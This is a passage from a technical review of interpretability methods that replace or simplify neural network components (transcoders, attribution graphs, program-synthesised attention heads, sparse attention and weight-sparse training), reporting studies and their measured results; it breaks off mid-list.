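The first step is to replace every feedforward layer's output with the transcoder's and leave the attention layers as they are. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts.

The test behind that figure used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with under 80% confidence, so the figure is not the rate for ordinary text. This selection excludes easy tokens, on which the two models probably agree more, and tokens the original got wrong, on which they may agree less. Barez and colleagues add that the test texts were short and similar to the transcoder's training data. The two models disagree partly because errors accumulate. The transcoder learned from the original's activations, but in the replacement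 model it receives activations that its earlier errors have already changed.

Results for images are similar. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 feedforward layers of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders. The new images kept the composition, object placement and style of the originals, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that replacing only an image classifier's late layers kept accuracy close to the original's, while replacing every layer for every part of the image lowered it.

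A replacement model that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt, the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record two things:

- the attention weights, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations between layers
- the difference between the real output and the transcoder's output, for every feedforward layer and token

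The local replacement model reuses the recorded attention weights and scaling numbers and adds the recorded differences back in as error terms, so every activation and the final output exactly match those of the original model.

This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee it. If a layer's real output is *y* and the transcoder's is *ŷ*, the local replacement model uses *ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*), which equals *y* whatever *ŷ* is. Even a transcoder with random weights would match perfectly, with larger error terms. It is more informative to measure how much of the result comes from the error terms, and to test whether the two models still agree when a researcher changes something inside them. The error terms stay fixed under such changes, so they no longer guarantee a match.

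### Drawing and pruning the graph

With attention and scaling frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. Researchers can draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the fixed weight between them. If a "Texas" feature receives 4 from "Dallas" features, 1.5 from "state" features and 0.5 from error terms, its total input is 6. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where they come from.

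Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The algorithm makes all edges positive and rescales the edges into each node to sum to 1. If A is the table of rescaled edges, then A + A² + A³ + … gives the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes. People then group related features by hand.

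A graph's replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. For example, if 70% of the output's input comes from features and 80% of those features' input comes from tokens, with the rest coming from error terms, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with an open-source library. They tried training directly for a high score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

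### Checking a graph against the original

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the ones that lead the model to name a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model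 answered "Sacramento".

Interventions don't always have the predicted effect. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digits and others estimate the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and takes its last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Researchers also often have to set features to negative values to change an answer, because setting them to zero has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

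Some of these checks cannot fail. To change a feature, the researchers overwrite the feedforward outputs over a range of layers and keep attention fixed. Direct effects on other features within that range follow from the same weights they used to draw the graph, so they must agree with it. Effects beyond that range do test the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

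Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the original model. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but they diverged quickly over further layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute its outputs differently from the original model.

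Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. One common cause of failure is frozen attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that attention picked out that word because it followed "Aunt", which is the interesting part. Unusual prompts also cause failures. When a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

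### A chess-playing transformer

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced the attention layers as well as the feedforward layers in a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The model has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They replaced the feedforward layers with transcoders and the attention layers with a large set of tiny heads, each of which moves a single number between squares. Each substitute had 16,384 features, with 30 active per square.

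The average error was below 30% of the size of the real output in every layer, and the substitutes explained over 60% of the variance. The fit was worst for attention in the middle layers. Three chess players rated consistency on a scale of 1 to 5, giving transcoder features 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the original model's neurons 2.05.

Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues computed the edges in their graphs by removing each feature's contribution from the network and measuring how much other features and the probability of a move changed. In one position, White could give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%.

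The mate depends on White's bishop on d3, which protects the queen on h7. Three attention features carried information from d3 to h7, and cutting that link reduced the probability of the mate to 23.4%. Subtracting the three features at twice their strength reduced it to 0.7%, but this goes beyond removing them and may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. Another feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

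They also concluded that White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, makes the network less likely to choose it. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. These similar results are good evidence that the feature represents the pawn and that the pawn lowers the probability of the mate. Lin and colleagues' explanation, that the network overvalues defence, has weaker support, because directly changing the features they think are responsible shifted the move probabilities by only two to four percentage points.

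## Replacing components with descriptions and programs

A transcoder's encoder determines when each feature switches on, so the written labels on the features don't affect how the network runs, even if they are wrong. A much stricter test of the labels is to remove the encoder, use only the labels in its place, and see whether the network still works.

### One layer in English

Paulo and Belrose ran this test on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They trained a skip transcoder for its feedforward part, with 32,768 features of which 32 are active on any token, and had a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature. Llama 3 8B, an open model about fifty times the size of Pythia 160M, then replaced the encoder. They gave it each feature's description and a piece of text, and asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how well the last token fitted the description. The predicted activation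 was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each.

The transcoder's own decoder converted the 32 highest predictions into an output that replaced the layer's output in the running network. The decoder and the skip term were still tables of numbers, so the English descriptions covered when a feature switches on but not the effect it then has.

Llama's raw predictions were high far too often to be useful. Paulo and Belrose corrected them with quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a feature's predictions but replaces their values with ones that match the feature's true distribution. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only the top thousandth of its predictions stay above zero.

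Even the intact transcoder raised the loss to that of an early version of Pythia 160M that had seen only 25% of the training data. With descriptions in place of the encoder, the loss matched that of a version that had seen 10–15%, about the same as setting the layer's output to zero. Ignoring all 32,768 descriptions and treating every feature as inactive would have been only slightly worse.

Rewriting only some of the features did not make the method work. When the researchers chose the features at random, using simulated activations harmed the model more than setting the activations to zero, so a wrong activation can be worse than a missing one. A sparse autoencoder on the same layer gave similar results.

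The rewritten model did beat zeroing when the normalisation used the true distribution of activations on the test prompts, which takes information from the answers. Paulo and Belrose expect that normalising with 100,000 prompts would also beat zeroing without using that information. They could not test this because 10,000 prompts already required 327 million predictions.

### Why the descriptions failed

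The problem is mostly that active features are rare. On any token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. Specificity is the share of inactive features that a predictor correctly labels inactive. At 99% specificity, the predictor would still raise about 320 false alarms per token, ten for every active feature. Paulo and Belrose observed a specificity of about 80%, which means roughly 6,500 false alarms per token. Even if the predictor found all 32 active features, only one in 200 of the features it flagged would be active. Reducing false alarms to 32 would require a specificity of 99.9%.

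The usual way of scoring descriptions understates how many false alarms they produce. Skip transcoder features get detection scores of around 80%, but half of the texts in that test activate the feature, whereas in the running network a feature is active on about one token in a thousand. Suppose a feature responds to Polish surnames and its description is "surnames". The description would separate Polish surnames from random text quite well, but it would also wrongly predict activation on other surnames, such as Smith and Jones. Normalisation sets most false alarms back to zero, but also removes many correct predictions.

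Paulo and Belrose conclude that the descriptions are not specific enough, and suggest writing them from pairs of very similar features to bring out the differences. They are probably right, but a better model than Llama 3 8B might have done more with the same descriptions, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

### Attention heads as Python programs

Code can be run without a reader to interpret it. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas wrote programs for every attention head in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B, Llama 3B and BERT-base, an older model whose heads can also attend to later words.

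The researchers ran each model on simple short stories and recorded how much weight each attention head put on each earlier token. They listed the largest 2.5% of these weights, as pairs of words with a number, in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed Python programs that take a sentence and return a full table of attention weights. The researchers scored each program by how far its table was from the real one, showed Claude the best program's closest and worst matches, and asked for one revision. The 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150 in total, or 9 cents each.

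They measured the fit by overlap, which takes the smaller and larger of the two tables' weights at each position and divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens and the program puts 1, 0 and 0, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. An overlap of 69% means the program puts about 82% of the attention where the head does.

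| Model | Heads | Overlap with the head's own program | Overlap with the best program for any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 46% | 61% or 69% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 28% | 67% or 74% |
| Llama 3B | 672 | not measured | 79% |

Where the table gives two figures, the lower one comes from the paper's appendix and the higher one from its main text. BERT-base had the worst fit.

Overlap with the best program rises with model size, and Hayes, Li and Andreas suggest that heads in larger models are more specialized. TinyLlama may also score higher than GPT-2 because there are more candidate programs for each of its heads, though that can't explain Llama 3B's lead over TinyLlama. Overlap with programs written for the head itself instead falls with model size, from 46% to 28%.

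For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. With 704 programs in the library, random matching would pick a head's own program for about one head, as happened in TinyLlama. The matches can still be right, but the method works less like interpreting each head and more like producing a varied set of attention patterns and finding the closest one.

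### Putting the programs into the network

The researchers then replaced heads with their best programs, starting with the closest matches. With 25% of the heads replaced, perplexity on the stories rose by as little as 16%, or about 0.15 in loss. By comparison, replacing only 5% of heads with a simple positional pattern raised TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000%. Programs with a higher overlap did less damage, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

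They also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect. Replacing up to 30–40% of heads did not significantly lower the scores in any of the four models. Each score comes from 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

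These results are much better than those for English descriptions, but the task was also easier because the programs replaced only the heads' attention weights. A program that directs attention to the previous word explains where the head gets its information, but the trained weights that determine what the head copies remain in place and unexplained.

Deleting many of the heads that are easy to imitate may have little effect on the model. A large share of GPT-2's heads fit programs that attend mainly to the first token. In a model that reads left to right, the first token's activations cannot depend on later tokens, so a head that attends only to that token adds much the same numbers whatever text follows. Hayes, Li and Andreas acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs are simple, and say that the small gains some models showed after a few replacements may resemble the effect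 of deleting heads.

Whether a head matters can also depend on the text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work on Llama 2 7B. In that work, zeroing the output of a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text did not change the loss on that text, but could have a different effect on code from GitHub. A program fitted to short stories might describe only how such a head behaves when dormant.

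Hayes, Li and Andreas also tried replacing heads with random programs of the wrong type. With 25% of heads replaced this way, TinyLlama scored 25.5% on both science benchmarks, about the same as chance. So the network needs roughly the right patterns, but this is a weak test of how much the programs explain. A wrong pattern gives later layers misleading information and may do more harm than deleting the head, as random simulated features did in Pythia. Comparing a program with deletion of the same head is more useful.

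### A formula for what the network stores

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations a network computes when it reads a problem. They tested whether a short formula of symbols and their positions could produce nearly the same numbers.

The formula has to record order. If each word has a list of numbers and a sentence is their sum, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" come out identical. The researchers therefore combine each word (the filler) with its position (the role) before adding:

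encoding = W(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and arranges the results in a table. Let dog be (1, 2), man be (3, 1), subject be (1, 0) and object be (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "dog bites man" gives a table whose first column is 1, 2 and whose second is 3, 1. Reversing the sentence swaps the columns, so the two sentences have different tables. W and b turn the table into a list the same size as the network's activations.

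The researchers choose the roles, and training finds the values for the fillers, the roles, W and b that bring the formula's output closest to the real activations. They then replace the real activations with the formula's output and run the rest of the network.

Such a replacement can fail, so its successes are informative. In small recurrent networks that reverse a list of letters, roles that count from both ends gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten networks. Roles that count from the right did nearly as well, but those that count from the left did poorly.

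The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for every token that varied between problems, at all 25 layers. With the best set of roles, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic.

They also edited the model's own activations by subtracting the formula's term for one word in one position and adding another. For −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this worked 97.8% of the time. Edits like moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" worked 98% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. These results are better evidence than the overall accuracy,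 because the formula predicts a specific new answer for each edit that the model would not otherwise give.

The formula might have memorised a separate list of numbers for each word in each position. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations of word and position out of the fitting and tested the formula on them. On every task except arithmetic, it clearly beat the best score that memorising could achieve.

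The formula replaces only part of the network's computation. It adds up a contribution from each token, so it can record the numbers in a problem but cannot multiply them. GPT-OSS's own layers still do the multiplication when they produce the answer. The researchers compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how it grew. A good fit also does not show that the network uses those exact roles, because roles that count from both ends can reproduce roles that count from one end.

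Like Suh and Jha's, the accuracy figures count correct answers rather than agreement with the original model. The difference matters most on syllogisms, where GPT-OSS is right only 76% of the time. The method also needs a person to guess the right roles for each task in advance, which is feasible for arithmetic with three numbers but not for ordinary text. The GPT-OSS experiments alone took over 3,000 GPU hours.

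### Prose and code compared

English can describe almost anything a feature might respond to, while code works best for things like position, punctuation and grammar. For example, no short Python function can pick out Polish surnames without a list of them. But a program gives the same output every time, and anyone can run it on new text and compare its output with the attention head's. An English description has to be interpreted by a reader, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiment the reader was a large network that nobody can fully explain.

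In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since trained a writer and a reader of descriptions together. Both are copies of the model under study. The writer receives a single activation and writes a few short passages about it, and the reader must rebuild the activation from this text alone. Training rewards the writer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalised the writer for drifting too far from that style.

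For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained 60–80% of the variance. Translating the text into French or paraphrasing it lowered this only slightly, so the two copies were probably not using a hidden code. But the text often contained false statements. For a passage about Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. On average, deleting true statements harmed the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual statements were true.

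Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this kind of test cannot establish that a description is true, only that it contains enough information to pick out the activation. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without summarizing it.

Editing the text and seeing what the model does is a better check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation as it planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's real activation. The rhyme changed to fit the edit about half the time. This method keeps the original activation, including everything the text failed to capture. When they instead replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6's rhyme did not change. The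 same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Prose also takes much more compute to check than a Python program, which can be rerun with almost none. Training the two copies for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and each activation requires generating about 500 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this makes it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

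*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features in a language between English and code. It combines a fixed set of patterns, some for exact wording and some for meaning, with modifiers such as context. The resulting descriptions were as accurate as those in ordinary English, and shorter and more consistent, which makes them easier to compare and check. However, matching the accuracy of English would not be enough to replace an encoder.

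## Retraining a finished network into a sparser one

Transcoders, programs and written descriptions imitate parts of the original network without changing its weights. Researchers can instead change the weights by training the finished network further, with an added penalty on complexity, until it does the same job in a way that is easier to follow. The outputs can stay very close to the original's, but the training doesn't require the new network to work the way the old one did.

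### Closing most of the attention links

Because a normal attention head gives every earlier token some weight, however small, a full account of one head on a 64-token text has to cover about 2,000 links between tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a yes-or-no gate on each link. To decide how much token *i* should take from token *j*, a head already multiplies a list of numbers from the first (the query, *q*) by a list from the second (the key, *k*). The gate reuses that score:

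probability that the gate opens = σ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)

Here σ is the sigmoid, so a score of 3 opens the gate 95% of the time, a score of 0 half the time, and a score of −5 less than 1% of the time. A closed gate removes the link, and an open one leaves the head's usual weight in place. The finished network's weights therefore load into the gated version unchanged.

The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open links, which training can lower in small steps. The objective is to

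minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to L ≤ τ

where Aₗ is the set of gates in layer *l*, E|Aₗ| is the expected number of open ones, L is the next-token loss, and τ is a ceiling just above the original's loss. A multiplier, λ, enforces the ceiling:

max over λ > 0, min over the weights, of [ Σₗ E|Aₗ| + λ(L − τ) ]

Training alternates between adjusting the weights to lower the bracket and adjusting λ to raise it. If the loss is above the ceiling, L − τ is positive, so λ grows and the next weight updates do more to reduce the loss. If the loss is below the ceiling, λ shrinks and the updates do more to close links. Researchers don't have to guess the right strength for the penalty, because the pressure to close links builds up until the loss reaches τ. When one model's loss jumped about 100,000 steps into training, the pressure eased until the model recovered. Draye and colleagues also found that an extra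 penalty for departing from the original network's predictions made training more stable.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Ceiling on the new loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the ceiling, so perplexity rose by roughly 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. OLMo also kept most of its scores on standard benchmarks. With 0.22% of links open, a GPT-2 head averages far fewer than one open link per token, and most heads pass nothing for most tokens.

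To find the circuit behind a behaviour, Draye and colleagues took a prompt that the model completes correctly and a corrupted version that it gets wrong. They overwrote one head at a time with its activation on the corrupted prompt and ranked the heads by how much this hurt performance. Then they kept only the top heads, froze the others, and counted how many they needed to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When the task was to finish copying a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the retrained one needed 9. In those nine heads, each token attends to a single token a fixed distance back, which is what copying a repeated string requires.

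They ran the same test on other tasks, such as choosing which of two people receives a gift or completing a year so that it comes after one already mentioned. The retrained models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The drop in heads is better evidence than the drop in links, because retraining removed no heads but closed more than 99% of all links, so any circuit was likely to have fewer links.

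Fewer links also help with attribution graphs, which normally treat attention as fixed and so don't show why a head attended where it did. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced which heads carried each connection in the graphs. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small" in the retrained model, compared with more than forty in the original. Tracing one graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

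### How much of the original survives

Draye and colleagues also compared the retrained GPT-2 with the original. On two tasks, they found that 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both. They compared each retrained head's open links with an equal number of the strongest links in the matching original head. Across 300 texts, 5–10% of the links matched, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

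The 40–50% agreement on heads may be weaker than it sounds, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many heads are in the lists. Two random sets of 60 heads out of 144 would share about 42% of their members, while two random sets of 10 would share about 7%. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in transformers trained to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The models' top ten heads overlapped heavily when the researchers used a fixed rule to break ties between equally important heads, and much less when they broke ties at random. Overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. Even a head that is important in both models may do something different in each.

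Draye and colleagues don't regard the low overlap as a failure. They say they aim to reorganise the computation rather than preserve the original circuit, because they think ordinary models spread simple behaviours over far more parts than necessary.

This makes the retrained network a poor guide to the original. Retraining GPT-2 can produce a network that copies with nine heads, but the original uses 61, so the simpler explanation leaves out at least 52 of them. A circuit found in the retrained network is still a useful source of hypotheses, such as that a certain head finds the earlier copy of a letter, but researchers must test each one on the original.

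It may make more sense to use the retrained network in place of the original. Its loss is slightly higher, but explaining it then explains the model people are using. This depends on the network also behaving well on longer texts. In a preliminary experiment with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, Draye and colleagues found that a gated Llama 3.2 1B retrieved hidden facts about as often as the ordinary version (91.9% against 91.8% on one test).

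### Deleting weights

Pruning deletes weights from a finished network and leaves the rest unchanged. It seems better suited to explaining the original network, since the remaining structure comes directly from it. Researchers usually train a pruned network a little longer to recover accuracy, but without a penalty that favours simpler computation.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The main pruning rule scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it acts on, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. With 70% of the weights removed and some further training, accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the original 83.7%. With 90% removed, it fell to about 62%.

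Pruning did make the feedforward layers divide more cleanly into groups of units. Zhang divided each layer's units into groups and compared the share of connection strength that crossed between groups with the share in shuffled copies of the same weights. The gap, which is larger when the groups are cleaner, rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%.

The network's decisions were no simpler, though. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of the network's 74,160 nodes that could reproduce its yes-or-no decision about that class while every other node stayed at its average value. The original needed 15.0% of the nodes on average, and the pruned versions needed 15.6% to 15.9%. The pruned circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights, but they contained no smaller a share of the weights that survived pruning. Part of the small increase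 in nodes came from the extra training, because a copy of the original given the same training without pruning also needed slightly more.

These circuits seem to capture what each class depends on. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights without any further training, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

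Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around a shortage of weights during training, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that has already formed. The experiment doesn't test this, because it doesn't include a vision transformer trained with few weights from the start. Language models trained that way have, however, had smaller circuits.

### Training with few weights from the start

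In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, the share they kept fell from 100% to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

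The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections in the weight-sparse models as in an ordinary model with the same loss.

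The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early feedforward layer produces one signal that is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second forward so that the network predicts the matching closing mark.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket. Long lists did cause this error, and ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

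The circuits can still be misleading. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits. Drori then changed a pronoun task into nonsense, so that a man's name should lead to the word "is" and a woman's name to "when". The circuit search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, even though no model had learned this task. A good task score doesn't prove that the model contains the circuit.

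In another test, the circuit had to complete sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her". Drori used only sentences with one man and one woman to find the circuits, so a circuit could succeed by picking the gender opposite to the second name. The full model wasn't doing this, since it also got 81% of sentences right when both names had the same gender, but many of the circuits got nearly all of those sentences wrong. Drori blames the search method, not the weight-sparse training. Drori also set unwanted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits with around 100 nodes.

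### Describing single weights

Researchers found all these circuits by starting from a task they had chosen. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from the weights instead and asked how many have a short description that holds across all the model's training text.

They deleted one weight at a time and recorded the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those tokens to a language model, which generated up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the tokens had in common. To score a function, they deleted the weight everywhere except at the tokens the function flagged, then deleted it only at those tokens. Suppose deleting a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it at the flagged tokens cuts the rise to 0.00004, the function recovers 90% of the effect. A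 weight passes if its best function recovers at least 75% of the effect, the remaining tokens account for at most 25%, and the function flags no more than half of all tokens. One weight in the OpenAI model passed with a function that flags the words "import" and "from".

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
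| Gao and colleagues, few nonzero weights | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, few nonzero weights | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, ordinary | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the feedforward layers. In the weight-sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose deletion did the most damage passed reliably. Changing the language model shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

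So training with few weights makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero ones still fail the test. Some of those may have a clear role that a short Python function can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that the functions predict when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes.

### Cost, and a cheaper route

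Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in training and in use, than ordinary models of the same ability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros break up. On an H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other circuits. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because routing each number separately takes up space on the chip.

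They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a challenge Barez and colleagues still listed in November 2026. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside of the approach, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid most of the training by starting from a finished model. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain many zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. They choose A and B to minimise the average of ‖*h*W − *h*AB‖², where *h* is the list of activations entering W, so the approximation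 is best for the activations the model actually produces.

Replacing one matrix at a time worked on models with up to 27 billion weights, and the resulting circuits had fewer connections than circuits built from transcoders with the same effect on the loss. Replacing all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 was harder because the errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the modified GPT-2.

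The rewritten GPT-2 still has about a third as many nonzero weights as the original, so it is far denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The further training aimed only at predicting text, not at matching the original GPT-2, so it is unclear how much of the original's computation the rewritten model kept.

### Bridges to a fixed network

Gao and colleagues connect a weight-sparse network to an existing ordinary one. They keep the ordinary network fixed and train the weight-sparse one, which has the same number of layers, alongside it. Before every attention layer and every feedforward layer, a pair of small translators, called a bridge, converts the activations of each network into those of the other.

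Let *d*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ be the activations of the ordinary (dense) and weight-sparse networks at point *i*. The encoder *f*ᵢ translates from dense to sparse, and the decoder *g*ᵢ translates back. Training minimises the usual next-token loss and three sums over all the points.

- Translation error: NMSE(*f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ), *s*ᵢ) + NMSE(*g*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ), *d*ᵢ), where NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target.
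- Dense to sparse: KL(*y*, Sᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ))), where *y* is the ordinary network's final prediction, Sᵢ is the rest of the weight-sparse network from point *i* onwards, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.
- Sparse to dense: KL(*y*, Dᵢ(*g*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ))), where Dᵢ is the rest of the ordinary network.

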